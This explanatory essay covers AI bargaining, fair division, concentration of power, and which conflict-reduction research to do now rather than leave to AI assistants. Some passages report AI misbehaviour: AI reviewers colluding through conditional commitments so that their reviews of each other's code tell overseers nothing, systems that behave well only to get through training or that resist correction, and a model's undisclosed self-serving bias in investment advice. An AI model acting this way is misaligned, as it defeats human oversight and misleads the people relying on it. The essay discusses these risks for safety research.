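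Stastny and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the total and others to maximise the total minus a penalty for inequality. All the agents also learned to punish a partner that stopped cooperating. The researchers then paired agents that had not trained together and scored each pair. A score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two standards, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

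| First agent's standard | Second agent's standard | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Total | 0.82 |
| Equality | Equality | 0.95 |
| Total | Equality | 0.12 |
| Equality | Total | 0.92 |
| Total | Accepts either | 0.69 |
| Accepts either | Equality | 0.91 |

Some agents treated a partner's attempt at a more equal outcome as cheating and punished it. That helps explain the score of 0.12, but the same two standards scored 0.92 with the roles reversed. A likely reason is that each agent's standard favoured the agent itself in the low-scoring pairing and its partner in the high-scoring one. The same applies to the gas field. If A's delegate argued for Nash and B's for Kalai–Smorodinsky, they would claim only 50 and 37.5, leaving 12.5 unclaimed. But loyal delegates will seldom argue for the rule that gives their own side less.

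The last two rows show a remedy. A flexible agent checks whether its partner is cheating or following another acceptable standard, and in the second case it may switch to that standard. One flexible agent was enough to undo most of the damage. But an inflexible partner can exploit a flexible one. If A's delegate accepts either rule and B's accepts only Nash, A gets 50 instead of 62.5. Each government therefore has a reason to send an inflexible delegate, the same incentive that drives a commitment race.

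These agents were small neural networks in simple games, and each had exact information about the other's payoffs. Unlike language models, they couldn't discuss their disagreement. The experiment still shows that cooperation can collapse between agents that are all trying to be fair.

Later work with language models suggests that being able to talk helps agents reach agreement but doesn't guarantee it. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a test of cooperation based on the board game Diplomacy, includes a proof that two players who border the same neutral province can face two efficient equilibria, with each player preferring a different one. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), language models negotiating for cars failed to agree in 330 of 1,080 trials. They generally agreed more often when their instructions stressed fairness than when both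 models were aggressive.

Two models told to be fair may still apply different standards. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found that models rank criteria of fairness in much the same order as people do, but accept fewer divisions as fair, and that they differ from one another. Most of them strongly favour divisions in which nobody would prefer someone else's share. Two governments that bought their delegates from different developers could therefore inherit a disagreement about fairness from the models.

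People often avoid such arguments because they share a convention. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), strangers who traded coloured chips anonymously offered roughly one chip for each chip they asked for, although they would never meet again. Agents based on GPT-4o gave away more chips than they requested. Negotiators that used statistical inference to choose their offers gained the most, even though others often rejected their trades. If negotiators like that become common, the human convention of even trades may not last.

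DiGiovanni notes that a safe Pareto improvement could make a breakdown less harmful even without an agreed standard of fairness, but A and B would still have to settle who gets the disputed 12.5 percent.

### People without a powerful delegate

Each state in the gas field has a delegate, but Vanessa Kosoy worried in the 2020 discussion of Critch's overview that some people might have no powerful AI on their side. She distinguished atomic alignment, between one AI system and one user, from social alignment, between all AI systems and society. Korinek and Balwit similarly distinguish direct from social goals for AI in *Aligned with Whom?*.

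Kosoy expected that if atomic alignment kept pace with AI's capabilities and social alignment didn't, powerful AI would serve a small part of the population. That minority could gain absolute power and abuse it, or split into factions that went to war. She thought this was arguably better than a future run by AI aligned with nobody, which would contain virtually nothing of value.

How AI would concentrate power depends on the returns to investing in it. If one enormous investment produces a system far ahead of all others, whoever controls that system has all the power. If the returns are modest, everyone may have a personal AI, but firms and governments can afford much more AI. Kosoy expected a free market to widen existing gaps in power until most people became irrelevant. She thought only regulation could prevent this, and compared such regulation to the state's monopoly on violence.

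For a single dominant system, she wanted either very secure control over access or AI that is democratic by design, meaning that it takes everyone's input and combines it reasonably. A city could try to imitate the democratic design by putting an elected council in charge of a system built for one user. But anyone who hijacked the council's channel to the system would gain all the system's power. The council would also have to work out for itself what to tell the system, and powerful optimisation could magnify the council's mistakes. If the council forgot to mention night-shift workers, a human planner might keep a night bus running anyway, while a system seeking every possible saving would cancel it.

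Christiano asked why firms and governments couldn't simply use AI to represent their shareholders and citizens. He also asked why a group that had gained far more power than everyone else would use whatever techniques researchers had invented for sharing power. He considered Kosoy's direct democracy a fairly unlikely route to a good outcome. He thought an AI-run procedure for combining people's interests was unlikely to replace the state, and probably shouldn't, even if the state controlled AI that was aligned with it.

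Christiano's question about motives is hard to answer, since inventing a good procedure doesn't make anyone adopt it. Kosoy accepted that politicians would have to put the procedure into practice, and pointed to Critch's argument that research can supply proposals concrete enough to base regulation on. Christiano's doubts about replacing the state seem right, because a parliament does more than add up preferences. Its members hear objections, change their minds and can lose their seats. But his own route depends on governments staying accountable to their citizens, which gradual disempowerment would make less likely.

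Another commenter hoped that the winners would share, for much the same reason that rivals might agree to share behind the veil of ignorance. Kosoy agreed that this might help, but less for people who never had much chance of controlling powerful AI and so had little to bargain with. People in most countries other than the United States and China are in that position.

### Fixing the participants before the rule

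The best reason to leave the choice of rule open is that people may understand the problem better later. Peitler was still finding objections to the Nash solution more than seventy years after Nash proposed it. Views about whose opinions should count also change. Baum mentions that ideas about madness have changed greatly over the centuries, so a system that had permanently excluded people for madness might have excluded the wrong ones.

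Unless something is settled early, whoever controls the first powerful systems may choose for everyone. *alignment is not enough* imagines a company, Onus, that obtains an AGI with a certificate of alignment. The paper argues that a more democratically legitimate body should eventually take control, and that planning can't safely wait until the AGI exists because of how others are likely to react. For instance, a government that expected Onus to keep control might try to seize the system first.

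Both arguments can be right, because people can agree on who will choose the rule without choosing it yet. A and B could promise today that both governments and the fishing towns on the coast will take part in deciding how to divide the gas, and leave the choice between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules for later. If the promise holds, a government whose AI gets better first can't use that lead to impose its favourite rule.

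But the choice of who participates can also change the result. In the city, the buses beat the metro by 60 votes to 40. Suppose that for every 100 residents there are 50 commuters from nearby towns who would use only the metro. If they can vote too, the metro wins by 90 to 60 under the same majority rule. Other groups can't speak for themselves. Baum points out that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and that future generations could vastly outnumber the living. If every copy of an AI system were given a vote, the owner of the most computers could outvote everyone else.

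If participants can admit others, a mistake about who takes part is easier to correct than a mistake in a permanent rule. They will often be reluctant, because if ten equal members admit ten more, each original member loses half their influence. Men eventually voted to enfranchise women, but in many countries women had to campaign for decades first.

The participants also need a way to decide on a rule. If A and B must both approve it and get nothing until they do, A can hold out for Kalai–Smorodinsky just as it would have held out for 62.5 percent. An interim arrangement would lower the stakes. Suppose A receives 45 percent and B 30 percent while they negotiate, and the other 25 percent stays in the ground. Each keeps its interim share if they never reach a final deal, so each could gain at most 25 percentage points from one. The limit on B's pipeline then no longer matters, and both rules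 give A 57.5 percent and B 42.5 percent.

If the interim shares were 40 each, both rules would give each government 50 instead. The two governments would no longer have to agree on a theory of fairness, but the interim shares would determine the permanent ones, so whoever drafted the temporary arrangement would strongly influence the final division.

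## Dividing the work between now and later

The two governments need their interim arrangement before anyone can advise them on a final one, so they have to write it themselves. They could leave much of the theory of fair division to AI research assistants. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni made a similar division in 2022, under the heading "Why not delegate work on conflict reduction?" They accepted that capable and aligned assistants could plausibly do technical research drastically faster than people do now, but still thought people should start on some of it.

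Two of their reasons follow from the ways loyal AI can still cause conflict. Research that arrives after a bad commitment can't undo it. And if an assistant has corrupted a government's thinking about how to bargain, the government can't count on that assistant to notice the damage.

They also considered what happens if alignment fails. AI systems could become misaligned, and resist correction, before they can contribute much to research on conflict. People would then never get AI help they could trust, but they might still lower the chance of the worst outcomes, such as a conflict that leaves the world worse off than extinction. For example, even without knowing what goals AI systems will end up with, developers can stop rewarding them for beating each other. Clifton and colleagues compared this to human evolution. An observer might not have predicted exactly what people would care about,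 but could have guessed from the competition among them that they would sometimes want to harm or help one another.

This only works early in training. Once a system behaves well just to get through training, rewards may no longer change its goals. Clifton and colleagues also thought it would be hard to steer how a misaligned system behaves in conflicts.

They accepted much of the argument for deferral. They wanted people to put off the questions that can wait and concentrate on how to use AI assistants well, because the assistants may be able to redo much of today's research. They granted that alignment research might be the better choice even for someone who only wants to prevent conflict between AI systems, and they asked for only "some portion" of the field's effort.

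One product they had in mind was a manual for the people who oversee intent-aligned AI. It would explain how to train the systems to avoid failures of cooperation, and it might include instructions to block some kinds of reasoning, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences. For the gas field, an entry might read: "Before the delegate makes any demand it can't withdraw, ask the ministers, and add a fallback in case the other side has done the same." Overseers need the manual on the day they first switch the system on. An AI research assistant could improve later editions, but somebody has to write the first one beforehand, because it governs how people use the assistant.

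### Sorting tasks, not topics

Four questions help to decide when to do a piece of work:

1. Could somebody settle the matter before trusted help arrives?
2. If they settle it badly, could people reverse it, and what would they lose in the meantime?
3. Would early work change what the help can do when it comes?
4. Could early work do harm?

If somebody may soon settle a question in a way that is hard to reverse, people should work on it now. If the question will probably stay open, but early work would make AI research assistants much more useful, people should do that early work now. Everything else can wait. If a task could cause harm, that is usually a reason to do it differently, such as more narrowly or less publicly, but sometimes a reason not to do it at all.

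When a matter is urgent but nobody knows a good answer, the most useful work is to keep the question open, for instance by setting a review date.

| Task | Could somebody settle it first? | Could people reverse it? | Would it improve later help? | Main danger | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write rules for how AI agents exchange offers | Probably | Yes, at a rising cost | A little | A bad standard spreads | Now |
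| Find out how early a surrogate goal has to come | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes | Small | Now |
| Build a surrogate goal into a powerful AI | Possibly | Perhaps not | Unclear | A hasty design becomes permanent | Not yet |
| Draft a treaty on the pace of AI and ways to verify it | Yes | Not once one side has won | Yes, by gaining time | Bad terms become permanent | Now |
| Study how AI systems' views of decision theory affect bargaining | Partly | Partly | Yes | Small | Prepare |
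| Extend a known proof about bargaining from two parties to ten | No | Yes | Hardly | Small | Leave |

An agent protocol is a shared set of technical rules that AI agents from different developers use to identify themselves, exchange offers and pay. Businesses won't wait for a theory of bargaining before they connect their agents. In the simulated market that Bansal and colleagues ran, agents tended to accept the first proposal they received. A protocol could require every agent to collect offers for ten seconds before accepting one. A developer can add that rule in an afternoon while a hundred shops use the protocol, but once a million have built their software around it, they all have to change together. The rule may also turn out to be bad, so the protocol's designers should plan from the start for later versions.

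Surrogate goals appear twice in the table because some work on them is urgent and some is premature. People need to know soon how early an AI has to adopt a surrogate goal, but a company that permanently installed one today might choose the wrong one.

A treaty on the pace of AI development is the clearest case for early work, because its purpose is to give people more time before they need AI's help. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents the best course of action that Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, can come up with, and imagines what would happen if America took it. The story starts on a timeline much like that of *AI 2027*, but gives America extra foresight and determination. A treaty drafted in advance can't make governments determined, but it can save months once they are. Those months are valuable if each breakthrough makes the likely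 winner less willing to share.

DiGiovanni, who raised the decision-theory question, considers it important but less urgent or less tractable than his group's other questions, and wants to leave it to AI research assistants. But he notes that more reasoning doesn't by itself correct a system's attitudes to decision theory, so later systems may inherit attitudes from earlier ones even if nobody locks anything in. That is a reason to write the question down carefully now and keep checking whether it can still be left for later.

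### Putting rough numbers on it

A simple estimate shows which of the answers matter most. Let s be the stakes, meaning how much people could lose from the problem, and p the chance that somebody settles it before trusted help arrives. Early work saves a share t of the stakes if that happens and a share h if it doesn't. The expected harm from early work is b. The value of the work is then:

V = s[pt + (1 − p)h] − b

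Suppose, using made-up figures, that the stakes are 100 points. A year of work by a small team saves 1 percent of them if help from AI assistants comes too late (t = 0.01). If the help comes in time, the team saves only 0.1 percent (h = 0.001), because the assistants would have done most of the work anyway. The expected harm is 0.1 points.

If p is 0.4, the cases where help is late account for 0.4 of the points the work saves, and the other cases account for 0.06. Subtracting the harm gives a V of 0.36. If p is 0.05, V is only 0.045, an eighth as much.

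Suppose the same team could produce 0.2 points by working on single-system alignment. It should choose the multi-agent problem if p is 0.4 and alignment if p is 0.05. The two options are equally valuable when p is about 0.22.

Part of the 0.2 may come from the multi-agent problem itself, because alignment work can make trusted help arrive sooner. If that help would save half the stakes when it arrives in time, a team that lowers p from 40 percent to 39.8 percent has already produced 0.1 points. People comparing the two fields should count this benefit only once, on the alignment side.

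The next table shows what happens to V when one input becomes half as favourable.

| Change | V if p starts at 0.4 | V if p starts at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.045 |
| Halve p | 0.18 | 0.023 |
| Halve s | 0.13 | −0.028 |
| Halve t | 0.16 | 0.020 |
| Halve h | 0.33 | −0.003 |
| Double b | 0.26 | −0.055 |

For the urgent problem, halving p, s or t is enough to make alignment the better choice, while h and b matter much less. Of these, t is probably the hardest to judge, because it depends on whether anyone today knows how to do something useful. If t is actually a tenth of its assumed value, V falls to zero, however urgent the problem is.

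For the problem that can probably wait, modest changes in the stakes or the harm determine whether early work has any value. But work that prepares for AI assistants may have a much larger h. If a year spent writing down clear questions and test cases raised h to 0.005, V would be 0.425 even with p at only 0.05. Good preparation can therefore be worth more than research on an urgent problem, provided that it helps the assistants five times as much as ordinary early research does.

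The formula leaves out diminishing returns, which make a tenth team worth less than a first. It also assumes that people's actions don't affect p, although a treaty could lower p. The formula is most useful when two people disagree about where to work, because they can each fill in the five inputs and see whether they disagree about timing, usefulness or harm.

### When cooperation research helps AI systems collude

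In the example, b = 0.1 corresponds to a 1 in 1,000 chance that early work causes the loss of all 100 points. If the chance were 1 in 200, b would be 0.5, and even early work on the urgent problem would do more harm than good.

Collusion between AI systems is one way this could happen. DiGiovanni hopes that AI systems will be able to make conditional commitments, such as a promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other party has committed to the same strategy. Two systems that review each other's code could each commit to approve the other's work if and only if the other had made the same commitment. People reading the reviews would then learn nothing about the code.

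Collusion between AIs threatens the deferral plan itself. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), a Redwood Research essay on handing safety work over to AI, mentions having many different systems check a task when people don't trust any single one to do it well, but this safeguard would fail if the checkers colluded.

How much a piece of research adds to this danger depends partly on who gains the skill and whether AI systems would have worked out the same technique themselves. If they would have done so a month later, the research brings collusion forward by a month. A study of how governments can verify a slowdown mostly benefits people, and a test that catches two reviewers colluding strengthens oversight. Training models to reach private agreements with each other is much riskier while nobody can tell whether they are aligned.

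Theoretical work falls somewhere between. If a method for avoiding costly fights is published, future models may learn it from their training data, and misaligned systems could then use it to settle a conflict that would have alerted people to what they were doing. But the method might also prevent a fight between misaligned systems that could kill a great many people. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

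DiGiovanni's group limits the risks of its own work in two ways. Its tests look for narrow, unmistakable errors rather than broad patterns of bargaining behaviour, because a change meant to prevent such errors could have large side effects. It also plans, for now, to keep a benchmark of research ability private, since an AI company that trained on it might improve its models' conceptual reasoning in general. The drawback of keeping it private is that AI companies are also best placed to correct the weaknesses it reveals.

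### How one research group divides the work

DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk is a detailed attempt at this kind of sorting. It concerns safe Pareto improvements, which make conflict less damaging without changing what anyone demands. It has separate parts for tests of current models, urgent conceptual questions and preparation for AI-assisted research.

The tests cover what models do and how they reason. A model fails if it recommends an irreversible commitment that rules out a safe Pareto improvement, even when the user asked for that commitment. It also fails if it misjudges whether a proposal is a safe Pareto improvement, presents a disputed point of theory as settled, or makes a high-stakes decision without looking up relevant information when it has the time and tools. The group will start with ordinary chats, then test agents that hand negotiations to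 other agents, and then use simulated worlds such as the one in *Welfare Diplomacy*. It will also check whether a simple remedy helps, such as giving the model something to read on the subject.

DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and he doesn't know how well results from current models will apply to future ones. If the group learns less from the tests than it expects, it will shift its effort to the other two parts. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about t, because the group finds out with fairly little effort whether early work is useful.

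The conceptual work covers only questions whose answers might come too late if left to future AI. Researchers ask when parties would want to take part in a safe Pareto improvement, and which early decisions by people or AI could make one impossible. They hope to collect enough scenarios to write a short checklist for AI developers. They would drop the checklist if most of the danger turned out to come from something it can't fix, such as a general rush to make commitments. They also plan to explain the problem to technical staff at AI companies.

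In the rest of its work, the group prepares to hand over to AI the problems that can wait. DiGiovanni has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, but they help with some conceptual tasks, and the number of these might grow quickly. The benchmark should replace this impression with measurements. He wants to know which tasks a model can do alone and where in the others it should stop and consult a person.

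By the middle of 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk had published a brief report on its first tests, produced some material on how to think about the theory, and started building the benchmark. It said that "very limited capacity" was holding the work back. In response, it set up a four-week online course for August, partly to find people to hire. The shortage of researchers matters for the estimate because there may still be useful tasks that nobody has begun, and because people need time to train, so a funder who waits until the problem looks urgent may find no researchers to fund.

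A 2026 post, also listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, argues that common ways of thinking about bargaining are confused, especially the assumption that the parties play an equilibrium. If that is right, an AI research assistant told to calculate equilibria for the gas field could have done flawless work on the wrong question. Conceptual work can change how people pose a problem, which is one of the better reasons to do some before handing the problem to AI.

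The group's plans for 2027 are provisional. DiGiovanni writes that it will keep asking experts for feedback and that he wouldn't be surprised if its priorities changed.

### Why conceptual research is hard to hand over

Drawing on Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, DiGiovanni describes three obstacles to handing over this work in his own field. People may be unable to tell good work from bad, the AI may have too few examples to learn from, and somebody has to do the tedious work of giving it the right context and tools.

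The most serious problem is that the work is hard to judge. An argument that "no deal" is the right baseline for measuring each state's gains cannot be checked line by line like a proof. A reader has to notice that last year's interim shares could have been the baseline instead, and fluent writing makes that harder to notice.

Small errors add up when one argument rests on another. Suppose two of every ten arguments from an assistant contain a subtle flaw, and reviewers catch one of the two and approve the remaining nine arguments. One in nine approved arguments is then flawed. If the flaws are independent, a conclusion that depends on five approved arguments has only about a 55 percent chance of all five being sound.

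DiGiovanni's benchmark deals with this by using questions whose answers his group already knows. Some will draw on results the group has proved but not published, so a model can't have memorised them. The benchmark will also include documents that confuse different meanings of "what you would have done without a safe Pareto improvement". Doing well on these would be some evidence of a model's ability, but it wouldn't show that the model would do well on a question nobody has answered.

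Redwood Research looks at a much larger handover, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building safer successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. For this to go well, the systems must not be scheming (secretly working against the people who rely on them), and they must be competent and well motivated on confusing work that is hard to check. Redwood expects people to hand over individual tasks well before they hand over everything. For example, people could keep making strategic choices until a later system is good enough at them.

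Redwood's main hope is that the first systems needn't be perfect, because they can improve the judgement of the next ones. Suppose a system with 10 flaws of judgement finds half of them when it builds its successor and adds one new flaw. The successor has 6, the one after that 4, and the next 3. A system that starts with 30 flaws might be so confused that it finds only one and adds two, so each generation is worse than the last. Redwood calls the starting points that lead to improvement a "Basin of Good Deference". It is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but unsure how hard it is to reach. If the first systems start there and have about a month's lead over outside dangers, Redwood puts the chance of managing the risks at perhaps more than 90 percent. The essay that gives this estimate mostly leaves aside scheming and other problems that could make tests misleading.

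Redwood also recommends handing work over to systems only slightly more capable than the task requires, because people can oversee weaker systems more easily. The first AI good enough to trust with alignment research may therefore not be good enough at bargaining theory, so help with multi-agent problems may come later.

The plan also creates a multi-agent problem. Redwood thinks the trusted systems might gain time by coordinating with foreign adversaries, sabotaging them or arguing for new policies. A rival government couldn't tell which of these to expect, and it might attack first to be safe. Even a country that hands its research to perfectly aligned AI needs to decide beforehand what that AI may do to other countries, and to convince them that it will keep to those limits. Redwood would leave decisions about Earth's long-run governance to people, so AI wouldn't choose the aggregation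 rule under its plan either.

### Getting better help, sooner and to more people

People can also work on the AI that will help with these problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest developing useful AI sooner, improving it for the tasks that matter, and giving more decision-makers access to it.

In the gas field example, testing and adoption took 6 months each, and help came 4 months too late. During the tests, the governments could have arranged secure access and their negotiators could have practised on an older model. The new system would then have been in use by month 16, with 2 months to spare, without any faster progress in AI.

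People can improve the help AI gives with these problems by collecting material that developers have little reason to collect. Useful examples include records of failed negotiations and arguments that look compelling but contain a subtle mistake, with the mistake marked. DiGiovanni's group plans to save such arguments as it comes across them. It also wants to avoid work that better models will soon make pointless. Elaborate prompts designed around the weaknesses of this year's models may be useless next year, but a collection of hard questions with reliable answers should stay useful.

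Wider access needs more care. If only one of the two governments has the assistant, it may get a better deal at the other's expense, and judging from Anthropic's market, the losing side might not notice. Giving both governments the same system at the same time avoids that. But every additional user of a powerful system could also misuse it, so wider access is easier to defend for an assistant that helps draft agreements than for one that could also design weapons.

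### Signs that waiting is going wrong

A decision to wait depends on forecasts, and people should say in advance what would change their minds. One warning sign is advice that depends on who stands to benefit. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues report an example in *Value Leakage*, a 2026 paper listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk. In their test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its own developer, than when it was OpenAI, and mostly didn't disclose that this had influenced its answer. The researchers conclude that current alignment training and tests don't adequately deal with the problem. A government can run a similar check by swapping the names of the two states in a question about the gas field and comparing the answers.

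Reviewers can also start to miss more mistakes without realising it. Suppose a research team tests its reviewers by slipping 20 flawed arguments into the work they review each quarter. If they catch 18 in the spring but only 9 in the autumn, after the team's AI assistants have tripled their output, the team is relying on the assistants far more than it intended. It should slow the assistants down or narrow their tasks until the reviewers can keep up.

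Other signs are unrelated to the quality of the AI. One state might publish a demand it can't withdraw, or gain access to the best system months before the other. A breakthrough might make it much clearer who will win a race. Any of these raises p and may move a task from "leave" to "now".

People can easily overlook the date by which they must start without AI's help. Suppose the two governments could draft a passable agreement on their own in 9 months. With a deadline in month 18, they have to start by month 9, a month before capable AI appears, so they would have to decide whether to begin based only on a forecast. They will have wasted some drafting if they begin and the AI turns out to be excellent, but they lose the right to drill if they wait and the AI is late.
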